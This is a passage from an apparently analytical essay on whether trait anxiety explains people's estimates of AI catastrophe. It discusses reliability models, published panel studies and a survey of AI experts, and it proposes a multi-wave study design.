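Temperament could determine people's beliefs entirely in the top row, but hardly at all in the bottom row. There, the correlation would fall to about 0.03 after five intervals, so the original ranking would be almost gone, while the ranking on anxiety would have changed much less.

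A real case in Schimmack's American survey closely resembles the top row. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire puts to them, and this habit correlated at 0.53 over each ten-year interval and 0.54 over the full twenty years. Because the correlation didn't fall between ten and twenty years, Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.52 with no real change in the habit. Someone who saw only the first two rounds might have concluded that half of it disappears in a decade. A disposition can evidently last twenty years even when single measurements of it correlate at only about 0.5.

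For neuroticism, the formula gives a reliability of 0.87 in the same survey and 0.84 with the medical students' correlations. Most of the variation in these scores therefore isn't error, and the modest change that remains seems to be real.

The method needs a large sample because its estimates can be very imprecise, especially when beliefs are unstable (*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, 1999). With 49 people, the number of researchers Zhang and colleagues could match, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.27 to 0.93 for the estimated reliability in the top row. With 400 people, the range narrows to between 0.40 and 0.62, which is enough to rule out the bottom row.

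### Splitting an answer into three parts

Heise's method also assumes that beliefs drift without any fixed point. If everyone has a personal baseline, the result can be wrong. According to the 1999 paper, even small departures from the assumed pattern can bias it badly. In 1995 the psychologists David Kenny and Alex Zautra proposed a model that allows for a baseline. Nestler, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2025) describe the current version in *Fitting single- and multiple-indicator STARTS models as dynamic structural equation models*. It splits the differences between people into a part that never changes, a part that carries over between occasions but gradually fades, and a part specific to a single occasion.

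If C is the share of variance that is constant, S the share that changes slowly, and a the fraction of the slow part that survives each interval, then answers k intervals apart correlate at

r(k) = C + S × aᵏ

These parts correspond roughly to the three accounts of a catastrophe estimate. A settled disposition belongs in C, the effects of accumulating evidence mostly in S, and answers made up on the day in the remainder. (The match isn't exact. Someone who was convinced by an argument at 20 and never heard a good reply would have a constant belief without any help from temperament.)

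The middle row of the last table shows why three surveys may not be enough. Correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 are what we'd expect if beliefs drift freely and answers have a reliability of 0.625. But they are also what we'd expect if 30% of the variance is constant, 40% changes slowly with half surviving each interval, and 30% is momentary. Longer gaps pull the two possibilities apart:

| Intervals between answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
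|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constant part | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 30% constant | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

If there is no constant part, temperament can't set people's usual level of worry. If the constant part is 30%, temperament could account for up to 30%. Four surveys would barely distinguish these two cases, but seven would probably be enough.

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, applied this kind of model to many earlier studies. After excluding unreliable variance, they found that stable influences accounted for 83% of the differences in personality traits. Changing influences mattered much more for life satisfaction, self-esteem and everyday emotions, where they accounted for 42 to 56% of the differences. A catastrophe estimate could well be more like these than like a personality trait,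 since people presumably judge their lives partly by what has happened to them recently.

Calling the momentary part "error" can be a mistake too. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A model like Heise's fitted the counts very well and put their reliability at about 0.65. Mistakes in the index would then account for more than a third of the variance in the counts, which Hargens and colleagues found hard to believe.

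They checked one year's counts against a second, independent index. The two agreed closely, and the reliability of each count was really about 0.94. Most of what the model had treated as error was real variation in output. Each chemist seemed to have a lasting propensity to publish, but had to write new articles every year, and some years went better than others.

Catastrophe estimates might work the same way. A person could have a lasting tendency to expect the worst and construct a new estimate from it each time, so that both today's 5% and next month's 15% accurately report what they think on the day. Under the model, the difference would count as noise. To tell real change from noise, researchers need two measures from the same occasion, as Hargens and colleagues had for 1967.

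### How temperament could matter even if estimates change

People have to turn a vague feeling into a number, and two people with the same steady unease might choose 5% and 20%. One person might also give both answers at different times. Temperament could therefore affect the feeling quite strongly but correlate only weakly with any one answer. Anxiety and Big Five questionnaires address this problem by combining many answers. The published reliability of Spielberger's trait questions implies that answers to two of them correlate at only about 0.29 on average.

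News can also change everyone's estimate without changing the role of temperament. If an alarming release doubles everyone's estimated odds of catastrophe, anxious people can still have the highest estimates. Temperament itself can shift in this way. The medical students' average neuroticism fell by about 0.3 standard deviations over their training, though their ranking was partly preserved.

Temperament could itself cause the instability, which would be more awkward for the original argument. Suppose a calm person always says 5%, while an anxious person says 2% in quiet months and 20% after a scare. The calm person has the higher estimate in quiet months and the anxious person has it after a scare, so a survey that compared the two occasions would find the ranking reversed. A survey that averaged over many occasions might find little relation between anxiety and people's estimates. Temperament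 would still explain these results, because it would determine how much a person's estimate changes rather than how high it is.

Researchers disagree about whether neurotic people have more changeable emotions. *Anxious Personality Traits*, a review, describes strong emotional reactivity as part of what neuroticism means, but notes that the psychologist Elise Kalokerinos has questioned this view. One difficulty is that people who usually report almost no negative emotion score near the bottom of the questionnaire's scale and have little room to vary, so calm people can look steadier than they are. Catastrophe estimates in raw percentages have the same problem, so researchers should measure reactivity in log-odds.

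*Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* shows how much a person's feelings can vary around a baseline. The study collected 3,207 reports from 106 people, about 30 each, on how neurotic they felt at that moment. People had different baselines and tended to return to them, but reports varied more within a person (0.47) than baselines varied between people (0.35). If these figures are variances, as is usual in this type of model, baselines account for about 43% of the differences at any one moment. Two reports from the same person, taken far enough apart, would then correlate at about 0.4, even though neuroticism is an aspect of temperament.

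*Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population* asked people twice about their autistic traits and tested what predicted how much their scores changed. The only significant predictors were how much their trait anxiety and social anxiety scores changed. Age, the time between surveys and changes in depression were not significant predictors.

The predictor here was a change in anxiety, not its level, so this finding doesn't show that anxious people are more changeable. It might also reflect careless answering, since someone who ticks boxes at random will be inconsistent on every questionnaire. In that case, though, one would expect changes in depression scores to matter as well. For catastrophe estimates, researchers would need to test both whether people with high trait anxiety change their estimates more and whether estimates rise and fall with anxiety.

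### Other reasons an estimate could be stable

High stability wouldn't show that the estimates come from temperament either. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw it as an agent that humans may fail to control. Safety researchers' average agreement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 for academics.

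The clusters also differed in what people knew, with the least concerned experts being the least familiar with concepts like "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Overall, 63% of the experts had at most heard of this idea. People don't normally unlearn an argument like this, so it could keep their estimates high for years whatever their temperament.

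Field's results have a weakness, since only about 10% of those invited replied and about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if anxious people read more about AI risk and this familiarity leads them to give high estimates. A survey taken at one time can't rule this out.

A person's social circle can have a similar effect. A safety researcher and a sceptical engineer each hear one side's arguments at work every day, and may lose standing if they change sides. Someone who has given a figure on a podcast has a further reason to repeat it. None of this requires a fearful or calm disposition. In the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues noticed signs that the sceptics might be more conscientious, and some early reviewers of their report suggested that the concerned group might be more open to experience, but neither trait is anxiety.

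An estimate can also look stable because people remember their earlier answer, and even long questionnaires may have a similar problem. James Conley, who published a study of personality stability in the 1980s, wrote in a comment on Schimmack's analysis that repeating the same questionnaire probably makes people look more stable than they are. He had intended researchers to use comparable but different questions on each occasion.

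Temperament and opinion can also both be stable without one producing the other. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* followed adults and adolescents over time. Neuroticism was fairly stable among the adults, with a coefficient of 0.73, but the study concluded that political attitudes don't develop from personality traits. If the same is true of opinions about AI, a correlation between anxiety and catastrophe estimates might reflect something that influences both, such as family background.

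### A study that could decide

A useful study would survey the same people seven times, at six-month intervals over three years. Three years is long enough to distinguish a constant part from slow drift in the earlier example, where the correlation between the first and last answers was 0.31 with a constant part and 0.16 with slow drift.

Each round would have two short surveys a few days apart. One would ask for percentages and the other for "1 in X" odds, in random order, with the event, deadline and examples unchanged. The second format would serve the same purpose as the second index for the chemists' articles. Suppose 30% of the variance in single answers is momentary, as in the earlier example. If the two formats correlate at 0.9 within a round, about 20 of those 30 points reflect what people thought that week, and the other 10 are error or a reaction to the format. Each survey should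 also include several catastrophe questions.

Participants would answer Spielberger's trait questions in the first, fourth and last rounds, and the state questions in every round. The researchers should also measure depression, because the trait anxiety scale seems to measure unhappiness in general. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss* cites a meta-analysis in which people with depression scored higher on the scale than people with anxiety disorders. Participants should also report which arguments they know, where they work, whether they have stated an estimate publicly, and whether they remember their previous answer.

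The possible roles of temperament would then produce different results:

| Role of temperament | Usual level of the estimate | Passing rises and falls | Size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sets how worried people usually are | Higher in people with high trait anxiety | No particular link with anxiety | Similar for anxious and calm people |
| It works through how often people feel anxious | Higher in people with high trait anxiety | Follow state anxiety | Larger in people whose anxiety varies more |
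| It sets how strongly people react to news | Little or no link with trait anxiety | Follow the news | Larger in people with high trait anxiety |
| It plays no part | No link once knowledge and workplace are taken into account | Follow evidence or chance | No link |

The last row needs some care because, if anxious people seek out arguments about AI risk, adjusting for what they know would hide a real effect of temperament. The researchers would have to check whether anxiety in the first round predicts who learns the arguments later.

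Researchers should also plan an extra survey round within a week or two of any major AI incident. Trait anxiety measured beforehand couldn't be a result of the incident, so they could test whether anxious participants' estimates moved further than others' and whether they moved back by the next regular round.

The sample has to be much larger than any so far. With 49 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.68, which is consistent with both a stable belief measured poorly and a belief that has largely changed. With 400 people, the interval is 0.42 to 0.57. Participants also drop out of long panels. At the dropout rate of the Fukushima panel on worry about radiation, researchers would need to start with about 1,000 people to finish with 400.

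Even then, a single answer would be weak evidence about temperament. Suppose 30% of the variance in estimates is constant and that part correlates at 0.3 with anxiety. If anxiety is measured with a reliability of 0.80, the expected correlation between one estimate and one anxiety score is only 0.15. With 400 people, the interval around it would be 0.05 to 0.24. Averaging each person's seven estimates would raise the expected correlation to about 0.21.

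The strongest evidence against a temperament explanation would be a large stable component in people's estimates, measured reliably in both formats, that was unrelated to anxiety even before adjusting for what people know. A low test-retest correlation would be much weaker evidence against it, especially if the anxious participants were the ones who kept changing their answers.
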